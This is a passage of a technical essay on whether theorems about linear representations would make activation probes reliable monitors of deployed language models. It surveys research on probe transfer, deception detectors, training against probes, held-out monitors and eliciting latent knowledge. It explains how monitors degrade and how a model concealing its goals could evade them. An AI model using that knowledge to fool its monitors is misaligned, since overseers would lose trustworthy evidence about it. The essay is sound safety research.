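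A theorem about pre-training concerns the function $h(x)$ that the network computes when pre-training ends. Later stages change the weights and replace $h$ with $h'$, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover the deployed model. The proof may not work for $h'$ either, because most existing theorems about language models assume that the network predicts text well, while reinforcement learning rewards something else.

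A mathematician could try to prove the clauses directly for the final weights, but would then have to choose a distribution of inputs. If they chose pre-training text, the theorem would apply to the right network but mostly cover inputs that an assistant rarely sees. The model's own conversations would be more relevant, but their distribution would depend on who uses the model and for what.

A theorem about pre-training does survive small changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

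$$|\,w\cdot h'(x) - w\cdot h(x)\,| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|h'(x)-h(x)\| ,$$

so if the old score was further from zero than the right-hand side, the probe's answer stays the same. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives some idea of the distances. In the reinforcement-learning checkpoints available for the models in the study, activations had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with those of the original. Two vectors of equal length with this cosine differ by 2% of their length. Distillation, which here means training on reasoning that a stronger model wrote, gave cosines of 0.79 to 0.96, which correspond to 65% and 28%. For changes that large the inequality is of little use, though a probe may still work, because only movement along $w$ affects its score. A developer's own reinforcement learning may also change a model more than these public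 checkpoints suggest.

### How fine-tuning moves a direction

Tsatsos tested this on four base models, which have only been pre-trained. The probes detected harmful requests and were trained on prompts from XSTest, where safe requests contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to a distilled reasoning model and a chat model built from the same base.

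The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If each group were spread equally in all directions and rotation were the only problem, a turn of 30 degrees would leave $\cos 30°$, or 87%, of the distance between the groups in the probe's scores. On the distilled models the probes kept 88 to 98% of that distance, more than expected from the angles. Part of the movement was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the scores.

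*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports less reassuring results. Duan trained probes for four concepts on two instruction-tuned models and kept the probes fixed while updating the models in 12 ways. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54% of cases, and in about one case in seven it left the probe with an AUROC below 0.70.

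The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Across all the updates, Duan's probe for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, but a probe trained on XSTest had one in only 8% of them. Tsatsos may have picked a concept that survives fine-tuning well.

When Duan's probes failed, the updated model usually still represented the concept. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases checked. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of a model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. So the read-out clause could remain true after fine-tuning while the weights $w_c$ that satisfy it change. A developer who has a proof for the original model and keeps using the original probe would get no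 warning that the probe had stopped working.

The use clause may be more fragile. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. The truthfulness direction stayed much the same, and they could use the base model's direction to intervene on the post-trained model. The refusal direction changed, and the base model's version had only a limited effect on the post-trained model. In Llama 3.1 8B, which both this study and Tsatsos's included, post-training seems to have largely preserved a read-out for harmful requests while changing which direction makes the model refuse them. A proof that a direction controls refusal in the base model would be poor evidence that it does so in the chat model.

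### Probes on unfamiliar lies

Most experiments on shift keep the model fixed and test a probe on inputs unlike the probe's training data. A different shift limits the guarantee, namely from the network's training data to other inputs. A researcher may train a probe on a few thousand examples of one kind, whereas the network's training text covers almost everything people write about. Lies told in pirate dialect are therefore new to the probe, even though the network has probably seen similar text. If the probe fails on them, the guarantee can still be true, because it requires only that *some* read-out works on average over all of $\mathcal{D}$.

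The pirate example comes from Kumar's tests on Gemma 3. He trained probes on answers the models gave when instructed to be honest or to lie, then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as Shakespearean, robotic or sarcastic. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485, no better than guessing. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it fell only to 0.759. Kumar attributes the difference to larger models following the style instructions more closely and so overwriting the cues the probe had learned.

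To remedy this, he added four of the styles to the training data, but he also moved to a different layer. The probe for the largest model then averaged 0.983 on the other four styles. At the new layer, the probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921, so most of the recovery seems to come from the choice of layer.

It is also unclear what the improved probe detects. In 29 to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model gave the right answer despite being told to lie. At the two model sizes he checked, the original probes told these examples apart from honest answers as well as they did successful lies. He concludes that the probes more likely detect the instruction than the deception. If so, they would not help detect deception by a model that had not been told to lie.

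Kumar also rejects the idea that deception has a single direction, because a probe limited to one dimension had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. That dimension was the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, which may not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. Each of his ordinary probes also uses a single direction, given by its weights, and they scored at least 0.998 on familiar data. The low scores of the one-dimensional probe therefore don't contradict the read-out clause.

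His transfer tests are stronger evidence that one dataset is not enough to identify the right direction. In the largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on the MASK benchmark, so it usually gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the lie. A probe trained on MASK had an AUROC of 0.402 on instructed lies.

Bajwa and Poesio also trained their deception probes on instructed lies. On similar examples, three of their five probes had an AUROC of 1.000. On two unfamiliar datasets pooled together, the best probe scored 0.722. When the datasets were scored separately, the best score was 0.992 on one and 0.706 on the other. In the easier dataset, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompt differs, whereas in the harder one the answers themselves differ. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.964 on the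 harder dataset with a much larger model, so size may help.

Their other probes also scored lower on unfamiliar inputs. The score of every probe for high-stakes situations fell by between 0.20 and 0.28 when it moved from invented single messages to real conversations. The best score for sycophancy fell less, from 0.976 to 0.879, on arithmetic questions that followed the same template as the training examples.

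In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether the training data for a probe that fails on a new dataset could have yielded a better one. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. They then searched the 100 principal components of the role-play activations for a small subset that would transfer. The weights still came from role-play alone, but the search used labelled examples from the new dataset to choose the components.

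With 8 to 15 components, the two poor scores rose to 0.929 for reports that conceal insider trading and 0.832 for deliberate underperformance. Role-play data could therefore support a much better read-out than ordinary training had found. But nothing simple in the role-play data identified that read-out, and the components the original probe weighted most heavily did not transfer well. This real network poses the same problem as the choice between $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,5)$, because the labels that distinguish the candidates come from outside the training data.

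Yoo and Skapars had some success without those labels by asking a language model to describe each component and rate how well it was likely to generalise. Keeping only the top-rated components gave 0.881 and 0.662, which closes 78% and 25% of the gap to the labelled search. The method did worst on underperformance, where the original probe had also transferred worst.

A detector may also fail because the model didn't write the examples it was trained on. Researchers often train a detector on off-policy lies, which someone else wrote and presented as the model's output, and then hope that it detects the lies the model produces itself. The same concern would apply to the guarantee, because all pre-training text is off-policy.

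Using their benchmark, Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) found that lie detectors fail to generalise across types of lie, and off-policy data was one possible reason. To test this, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies that models told of their own accord under pressure, in 12 settings (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*). They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the types of lie to answer the question "Did you lie?" The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning it.

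On-policy data was therefore not enough to make the detectors transfer reliably. These detectors used the whole network, so the failures were not due to linearity. Transfer depended on surface similarity. For example, a detector trained on false claims of inability in one task also worked on deliberate underperformance at chess. Some of the failures may come from the labels, about a quarter of which changed when a judge model reviewed them.

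More varied training data helped in Kumar's experiments but not in those of Hopkins and colleagues. This is probably because Kumar's unseen styles all kept the same instruction to lie, while the unseen lies of Hopkins and colleagues arose in other ways. Cooney's trained liars, on which activation-based detectors did very badly, differed in both the model's weights and the kind of lie.

These scores are all AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, but the read-out clause includes a constant $b_c$ that can fail on its own. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest. On the same base models, that threshold caught only 19 to 34% of the harmful requests in a second benchmark.

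### What would make the structure carry over?

An optimist can reply that these failures come from narrow probe data, whereas pre-training data is broad. New text also has the same causes as old text. For example, the season will affect how often "ski" and "beach" appear in next year's news, as it did in last year's.

This hidden cause is why the circle of months survived when Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between months. But they deleted them before computing the word vectors, so their result shows that two somewhat different sets of training data can give the same structure, not what a finished network will do with an input unlike any of its training data.

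*H-Probes* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. It reports that probes trained on activations for trees one or two levels deep also worked on trees with three or four levels, and in more natural settings such as school maths problems. The network's own training data probably included deep hierarchies, though, so these test inputs too differ more from the probes' training data than from the network's.

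To turn the optimist's reply into a guarantee, we need an assumption about how the network treats new inputs. The natural one is that it encodes the hidden causes in the same way everywhere. Let $z_1,\dots,z_k$ be the hidden variables behind an input, and suppose that for all inputs, old and new,

$$h(x) = h_0 + z_1 v_1 + \dots + z_k v_k$$

with the same vectors $v_j$. This is essentially the completeness clause without its restriction to $\mathcal{D}$. If the concept is $z_1$, the probe's error $w\cdot h(x)+b-z_1$ is a linear function of the hidden variables plus a constant. Now suppose that the error is zero on all training inputs, and that the variables take enough different combinations there that no fixed linear equation connects them. The only such function that is zero on all these inputs is zero everywhere, so the probe is also right on every new input.

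In our toy network, whether the read-out works on new inputs depends on more than the density ratio. Suppose the training data contain casual English at $(0,0)$, casual French at $(1,0)$ and formal English at $(1,1)$, but no formal French. A correct read-out for French gives 0, 1 and 0 on these, in that order. The only linear read-out that does so has weights $(1,-1)$ and constant 0. Formal French has probability zero in training, so the density ratio is infinite. But if the network adds its concept vectors as usual, formal French is at $(2,1)$, and the read-out gives $2-1=1$, which is correct. If the network instead placed formal French at $(1,2)$, the read-out would give $-1$, although the proof about the other three kinds of sentence would still be valid.

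For a probe with small errors instead of none, the mean squared error can grow by at most the factor

$$\kappa = \max_u \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{Q}}[u(z)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[u(z)^2]} ,$$

where $u$ ranges over all linear functions of the hidden variables, constants included. Suppose that one variable typically has a size of 0.1 in training and 1 in deployment, and that no other combination grows more. Then $\kappa$ is 100, and a squared error of 0.001 can rise to 0.1. In the example of the two probes, the third coordinate never varied in training, so $\kappa$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

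This factor is much easier to work with than the density ratio. It can be small even if no deployment input appeared in training. If the vectors $v_j$ are linearly independent, a developer can estimate it without labels by checking whether activations in deployment spread further in any direction than they did in training.

The assumption of a constant encoding is harder to check. Low spread doesn't establish it, because a network could map a new combination of concepts to an ordinary point that already represents something else. Researchers can label and test the combinations they think of, but the rest would require a theorem about the network's behaviour outside $\mathcal{D}$.

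The assumption could well fail on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that their linear probe missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts, and they point out that language models themselves have trouble with long texts and conversations of many turns. If a model fails to track what a long conversation is about, its activations may no longer contain the concept, and then no read-out can recover it.

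## Would the proof survive pressure on the network's internals?

When users ask new questions or a developer fine-tunes a model to be more helpful, the activations change for reasons unrelated to any probe. The danger is greater when there is pressure towards activations that the probe misclassifies. Suppose the activations for an input move by a vector of length 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the probe's weights also have length 1. Only the part of the move along the weights affects the score. If the direction is random, that part typically has length $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64. If the pressure is towards low scores, the whole move can lie along the weights, and the same amount of change shifts the score 64 times as far.

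### Where the pressure comes from

One source of pressure is a training signal that depends on a monitor's reading, because each training step then favours whatever improves the monitor's score, whether that is better behaviour or activations that the monitor misreads. Another is a user who chooses inputs to mislead a monitor. The last is a model that has reason to be misread, for example because its developers would retrain it if they knew its goals. In its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls this "deceptive alignment" and lists it as a possible kind of misalignment that would not show in the data from later training. Activation monitors have failed under such pressure in published experiments.

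The guarantee applies to one function $h(x)$ and one distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Training on a monitor's score changes the function, and a hostile user changes the distribution. A model that conceals its goals may change neither. The theorem could hold for its final weights and training text even if the concealment happens in situations too rare to affect the average.

Developers have the most experience with pressure from hostile users. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes activation probes as a deployed part of safety infrastructure, but notes that the systems it covers, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, target misuse. Neither system addresses how reinforcement learning might affect a probe.

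### A different loss

The theorems about language models mostly start from a network that predicts text well, which means that it has a low cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{pred}}$. If training also depends on a monitor, the network minimises something else:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[m(h(x))\big] ,$$

where $m$ is the monitor's score and $\lambda$ is the weight that training gives it. A theorem about networks that minimise $L_{\text{pred}}$ does not describe networks that minimise $L$. Similarly, a proof that every fastest route into a city crosses a certain bridge would be no use to a driver who also wants to avoid tolls.

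Identifiability doesn't close this gap, because it fixes only the components of a representation that affect the output. Prediction doesn't constrain the other components, so even a tiny $\lambda$ can determine them.

For components that do affect the output, prediction resists the change. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which training lowers the monitor's score without improving the behaviour, and suppose that this raises the prediction loss by $\tfrac{k}{2}\delta^2$. Training then minimises

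$$\tfrac{k}{2}\,\delta^2 - \lambda\,\delta , \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta = \frac{\lambda}{k} .$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the score moves by 0.01 if $k$ is 10 and by 1 if $k$ is 0.1. Under this formula, the movement grows without bound as $k$ approaches zero.

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI in effect argues that $k$ is large and $\lambda$ small. The team calls internal representations "load-bearing" because entirely new ones are hard to create in post-training, and suppressing old ones tends to make a model less capable. It also argues that typical reinforcement learning puts less pressure on internal features than on outputs. The team reports surprisingly little optimisation against probes in its own experiments, but still lists robustness under adversarial pressure as something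 researchers need to demonstrate.

The use clause would support part of this argument. It implies that moving the activations along a concept's vector $v_c$ changes the output, which usually reduces performance. But moving the activations in other directions can also change a probe's score, and the clause doesn't imply that those moves reduce performance. The guarantee would help only if a theorem gave a lower bound on $k$ for every change that affects the score.

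### Average case and worst case

The read-out clause is an average-case statement, and pressure calls for a worst-case one:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average case:}\quad & \exists\, w,b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell\big(w\cdot h(x)+b,\;c(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon\\[4pt]
\text{worst case:}\quad & \exists\, w,b\;\;\forall\, h'\in\mathcal{H}\;\;\forall\, x\in S:\quad \ell\big(w\cdot h'(x)+b,\;c(x)\big)\le\varepsilon
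\end{aligned}$$

Both lines begin with "there is a probe". The first requires the probe to be right about one network on most inputs. The second requires the same probe to be right about every network in $\mathcal{H}$, the set that the pressure could produce, on every input in $S$, the set that somebody could choose. A probe that is wrong on 0.01% of a million typical inputs makes 100 errors. Those errors barely change its average accuracy, but someone who wants the probe to give a wrong answer needs only one such input.

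The order of the quantifiers matters too. If we write "for every $h'$ there is a $w$", each network has a good probe, but the probe may differ between networks. That would justify fitting a new probe after every change to the network, but not relying on the old one.

Ordinary tests support only the first line. A clean result on random examples limits the average error, but not the error on inputs that somebody picks. Anthropic used a harder test in its work on monitors that use less compute by reusing the model's own computations. The test included prompts that outside testers had written to attack other classifiers. Anthropic's best method did slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25% to the compute. Anthropic still advised against taking this result at face value before adaptive red-teaming, in which testers adapt their attacks to the particular monitor. The prompts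 in its test were attacks on a different $w$ and $b$, whereas the worst-case statement covers inputs that people choose after they know the probe.

### Keeping monitors out of training

A developer can avoid the first kind of pressure by never training on a monitor's score, which sets $\lambda$ to zero. Many safety researchers treat this as a rule, and some call breaking it "the most forbidden technique". Their main reason is that developers need some evidence about a model that training has not optimised.

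In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda argues against treating the rule as a blanket ban. All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow optimising outputs but forbid optimising internals. He thinks whether this is acceptable depends on facts nobody has yet established, including how easily a probe breaks. He also doubts that frontier developers will train on internals soon, because changing their software would be a "massive pain". A commenter replied that it would take a few days at most. If the commenter is right, engineering difficulty offers little protection against such training.

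Experience with chains of thought suggests that developers may also break such a rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says Anthropic reported that an error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Mythos's training. The same error had affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI had similar accidents. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well the company could monitor the reasoning, but OpenAI would expect a loss under enough pressure and still aims to keep chains of thought out of grading. These incidents involved written reasoning, so they are evidence about developers' processes and not about how activations respond.

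For the guarantee to apply again, a developer would have to show that the monitor had influenced neither the reward nor the choice of training data. The theorem would also have to cover the loss the developer used, since reinforcement learning differs from prediction even without a monitor. Keeping the monitor out of training would not address hostile users or a model that already has something to conceal.

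### Holding a monitor back

A developer who trains on one monitor can reserve another for checking, but this works only if the reserved monitor makes different errors. Suppose two linear probes have weight vectors of equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9. Moving the activations along the first probe's weight vector then changes the second probe's score 90% as much as the first's. The guarantee doesn't help here, because two probes can both satisfy the read-out clause whether or not their errors under pressure are related.

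*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained against*, a report from Aether Research, tested this in one small model on coding tasks. Some held-out monitors became worse at separating bad behaviour from good, while training with a strong monitor seemed to improve most of the others. The researchers say they could not have predicted the direction of the effects between probes and language-model monitors. The individual figures are uncertain because the report covers one model, one environment and few runs, but it does show that keeping a monitor out of training is not enough to make it independent.

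In some cases a reserved monitor still separated the two kinds of behaviour, but its scores for the bad kind had fallen. For a linear probe, this would mean the weights $w$ still worked but the constant $b$ did not. A developer could fix this by setting a new threshold if they had correctly labelled examples from the trained model.

If a developer retrains a model until it passes the reserved monitor, the monitor also becomes part of the selection process, even though no reward depends on it. Suppose each faulty version has a 10% chance of passing and the monitor's errors are independent. If the first ten versions are all faulty, the chance that at least one of them would pass is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

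The Aether researchers recommend having empirical or theoretical reasons to expect that a reserved monitor will not degrade. A theoretical reason would be a version of the worst-case statement in which $\mathcal{H}$ contains every network that training on the first monitor could produce and $w$ belongs to the reserved monitor. The developer would also have to limit how often the reserved monitor's result influenced a decision to retrain.

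### Comparing the network before and after

Developers can also look for damage directly by comparing the activations before and after training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) distinguishes between a frozen probe, which keeps its weights from before training, and a refitted probe, which learns new weights from the trained network. The refitted probe may work where the frozen one fails, as with Duan's probes after fine-tuning.

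The paper cites Nabi (2026), who found that one reinforcement-learning method rotated a probe's direction but preserved its accuracy after refitting. It also cites more encouraging work in which a probe from before training stayed largely reliable even though training used its score, as long as the training algorithm received no gradient through the probe, which would have given it each activation's effect on the score. In a study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), which the paper also describes, refitted probes could still separate honest code from code that exploited the tests, but those for deception in general did much worse. So a successful check on one concept doesn't guarantee success on a broader one.

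Nanda expects that developers who train a network against a frozen probe could probably still fit a new one afterwards. He worries more about training against a probe that is repeatedly refitted, because this could produce a network whose representations no probe can easily read. Repeated refitting puts pressure on the existence of any good $w$, rather than only on the one $w$ used by a frozen probe.

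A comparison could restore the read-out clause if it established that, for some invertible matrix $A$,

$$\big\|h'(x)-A\,h(x)\big\|\le\rho \quad\text{for every } x\in S .$$

As with fine-tuning, a probe with the weights $w'=A^{-\top}w$ would then give the same answer as the old one wherever the old score was further than $\|w'\|\,\rho$ from zero. But measurements on a sample can't establish a bound for every input in $S$. Comparing outputs can't establish one either, because Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical predictions can come from very different representations.

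The comparison also needs a reliable first measurement. Anthropic's risk update mentions that some misaligned behaviour may come from pre-training and survive all later training. If such misalignment had already made the model's activations misleading before the first measurement, the two measurements could agree perfectly and both be misleading.

### When training with a detector made models more honest

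Training with a detector does not always make matters worse. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) simulated labellers who preferred a lie unless a detector flagged it. Their dataset contains about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts information in the prompt. They trained a linear detector on 5% of the examples, used it to help label the rest, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on those labels.

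With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of one trained model's answers were lies. Without a detector, the labellers would have preferred the lie about 73% of the time. A second training method, which learned from existing pairs of answers rather than the model's own attempts, kept lies below 25% at all realistic detection rates. Models were also more honest when training penalised them more strongly for moving away from an honest reference model. With less accurate detectors and a weak penalty, the method that used the model's own attempts could produce mostly dishonest models.

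The rewards in this experiment were 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a random lie earns on average

$$2(1-t)-t = 2-3t ,$$

which is less than 1 as soon as $t$ exceeds one third. Yet Cundy and Gleave recommend detection rates above 90%. The calculation assumes that the model lies at random, whereas training can favour the lies that the detector misses. A detection rate that would deter the average lie may therefore be far too low.

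Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations, not those of the model they were training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, also runs its probes on a frozen copy when it uses them as rewards to reduce false statements, and says that this keeps the model being trained from learning to evade them. A theorem about the original network then stays true, because that network never changes. But training still optimizes the text given to that network, so a developer relying on the guarantee would need the worst-case statement to hold for every text that the trained model might write. Probes on a frozen copy also can't show what the trained model believes, although they can detect that an answer contradicts the prompt.

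If the probe reads the trained model instead, the guarantee is not restored even if training produces an honest model. The developer would need a proof for the new loss, with separate limits on misses and false alarms, because lies would be so rare that a probe that never flagged one would meet a limit on overall error.

The dispute over whether to train on probes is largely about whether it is easier for the network to become honest or to change how the probe reads it. Nanda argues that a probe does not have to be unbreakable, because training tends to take the easiest route and should favour honesty if that is the easier change. The forum post *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to …* accepts a similar test, but asks for features that are *much* more robust to optimisation than the misbehaviour, and doubts that people who train on probes can explain why their features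 would be. A proof that honest behaviour is always the easier change would answer that objection, but none of the guarantee's four clauses compares the difficulty of the two changes.

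## Would the proof cover concepts that people have never written about?

The guarantee covers a named class of concepts over the training text, so it includes only concepts that people have thought of and written about. A capable model may also use other concepts. The reason a concept is missing from the text determines whether the model could have a direction for it and whether anyone could label examples of it.

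People have some concepts that they rarely write down. A baker can feel when dough is ready, but a recipe usually gives only a kneading time. A network could still learn a direction for readiness if it helps predict the rest of the recipe, although rare concepts seem less likely to be linear. Bakers could label the examples, but they would have to work from written descriptions. If a description leaves out how the dough feels, neither a baker nor a probe can recover that information.

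A network can also learn a concept through reinforcement learning or self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. A theorem about predicting human text wouldn't cover that concept. A mathematician could try to prove the guarantee over the program's own games instead, but would still have to decide which concepts to put in $\mathcal{C}$. Experts might recognise the concept if they saw examples of it.

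The hardest case is a concept for which people have neither a word nor a test. Suppose someone had trained a network on hospital records in 1800. It might have learned a direction for bacterial infection, because infection predicts who dies, but no doctor could have labelled which patients were infected. $\mathcal{C}$ can include such a concept if it is defined as all the hidden variables behind the data, as in the theorem by Liu and colleagues, but not if it is a list. With that definition, the doctors would know from the proof that the network had a direction for every hidden cause of death, but not what the causes were.

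### Chess ideas without names

The best evidence on self-taught concepts comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. In each position the search produces a best line of play and several worse ones. If a concept motivates the plan, it should be more present along the best line. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the best line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ those on a worse line that branches off at step $j$. Schut and colleagues look for the vector $v$ that solves

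$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_{t,j}^- \ \text{ for all } t \text{ and } j .$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. The zero vector also satisfies these inequalities, so in practice we have to require some gap between the two sides. For plans that avoid something, we reverse the inequality.

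Schut and colleagues assume from the start that the concept is linear, and finding such a vector is no evidence that it is. The two layers they used have 16,384 dimensions each, while a line of 20 moves with 15 branching points gives only 300 inequalities. If the 300 differences $z_t^+ - z_{t,j}^-$ are linearly independent, some vector has a dot product of exactly 1 with each of them, whatever they mean. The evidence has to come from how well the vector works on other positions.

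To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each candidate vector, they then collected other positions where the same inequalities hold, called prototypes. As a student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For concepts that passed, a student trained on prototypes improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level of performance that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach.

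The last filter was for novelty. In one layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, and those from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if its vector was easier to reconstruct from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of 1,000 original candidates would remain. Because the filter compares only games, it could keep an idea that a grandmaster already understands but has never had occasion to play.

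Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

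Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern and average imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable evidence of improvement.

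The cause of the improvement is less clear. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped settle this, and the experiments with student networks included such a comparison.

One concept shows that a person can make progress without a definition. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3, where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The detour matters because White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is good for White with the pawn on h6 and losing without it. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common,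 but the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4.

So at least some directions in a self-taught network correspond to ideas that carry over to new positions, and people can probably learn some of them. The study doesn't show how many unfamiliar concepts are linear or teachable, because the method finds only vectors and the filter keeps only concepts that another network could learn. AlphaZero's moves could also serve as the correct answers, because they win games. We would have no comparable way to check answers for a concept that a model uses when it reasons about its overseers.

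### What is true and what a person would believe

Labelling can fail even for a familiar concept if the model can detect whether it applies in situations where people can't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond. A network predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that puts a fake in front of the camera looks as good as one that protects the diamond. The network may still represent that the diamond is gone, because predicting the video required modelling the plan's effects.

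"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes training a reporter, an additional output that answers questions using the network's internal state. A linear probe is a very simple reporter. The goal is to get a direct translator, which reports what the network has inferred, but training might instead produce a human simulator, which reports what a person who saw the video would believe. People can label only the situations they understand, and both reporters give the same answers in those situations.

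Suppose the activations are $(t,\,3b)$, where $t$ is 1 if the diamond is there and $b$ is 1 if a person watching the video would believe it is. Both concepts then have a perfect linear read-out, and together they account for all of the activations. The labelled data contain only the situations in the first two rows of the table, and a score above 0.5 means "the diamond is there".

| Situation | Activations | Score with weights $(1,0)$ | Score with weights $(0,\tfrac13)$ | Score with weights $(0.1,0.3)$ |
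|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera shows it | $(1,3)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond gone, camera shows an empty stand | $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond gone, camera shows a fake | $(0,3)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

All three probes fit the labels perfectly. Training that penalises large weights gives the weights $(0.1, 0.3)$, and that probe misses the theft. This happens only because the network represents belief with larger numbers than truth. If the activations were $(3t,\,b)$, the same training would give the weights $(0.3, 0.1)$ and a score of 0.1 for the fake, so the probe would catch the theft. No clause of the guarantee fixes the relative scale of truth and belief.

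A proof that $t$ and $b$ are both linear therefore shows that the probes $(1,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac13)$ exist, but the developer still doesn't know which one the trained probe resembles. Testing the probe on new examples wouldn't help if the same people label them under the same conditions.

Labelling errors make this problem worse. If a fake fooled the labellers in 10 of 1,000 examples, the truth probe makes 10 "errors" on their labels and the belief probe makes none. Christiano and colleagues point out that training then selects for the belief probe, which they call the human simulator.

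Linearity helps in one respect. A linear probe is too simple to work out what a person would infer from a video, so it can report human beliefs only if the network already represents them. Unfortunately, a language model probably does represent them, because it learned to predict what people write. A network trained only on video may not represent people's beliefs, but it has to represent what the camera will show, and in this example that is also what a person would believe.

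### Attempts to separate the two

Better labels may be enough for many practical purposes. Researchers could secretly replace the diamond with a fake and label the example "gone", which adds the third row of the table to the training data. Only the weights $(1,0)$ fit all three rows. But those labels still record what the researchers believe, and a cleverer plan could deceive them too. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes the underlying worry as a gap between what training can build into a network and what human scientific inquiry could come to understand with similar computing resources. If that gap is real, more careful experts would only postpone the problem.

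Other replies try to favour the direct translator without new labels. Christiano and colleagues wrote their report at the Alignment Research Center, which then offered prizes for such ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and gives a counterexample to each. Under the Center's strict standard, a proposal fails if it breaks down in any plausible case, however unlikely.

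One proposal penalises a reporter for abrupt changes in its answers. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the robber raises a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until the movement fits between two frames. The diamond is gone every time, but a viewer's belief about it flips suddenly once the movement becomes invisible. The Center's counterexample is a network that stores facts as something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so the honest answer would also change abruptly.

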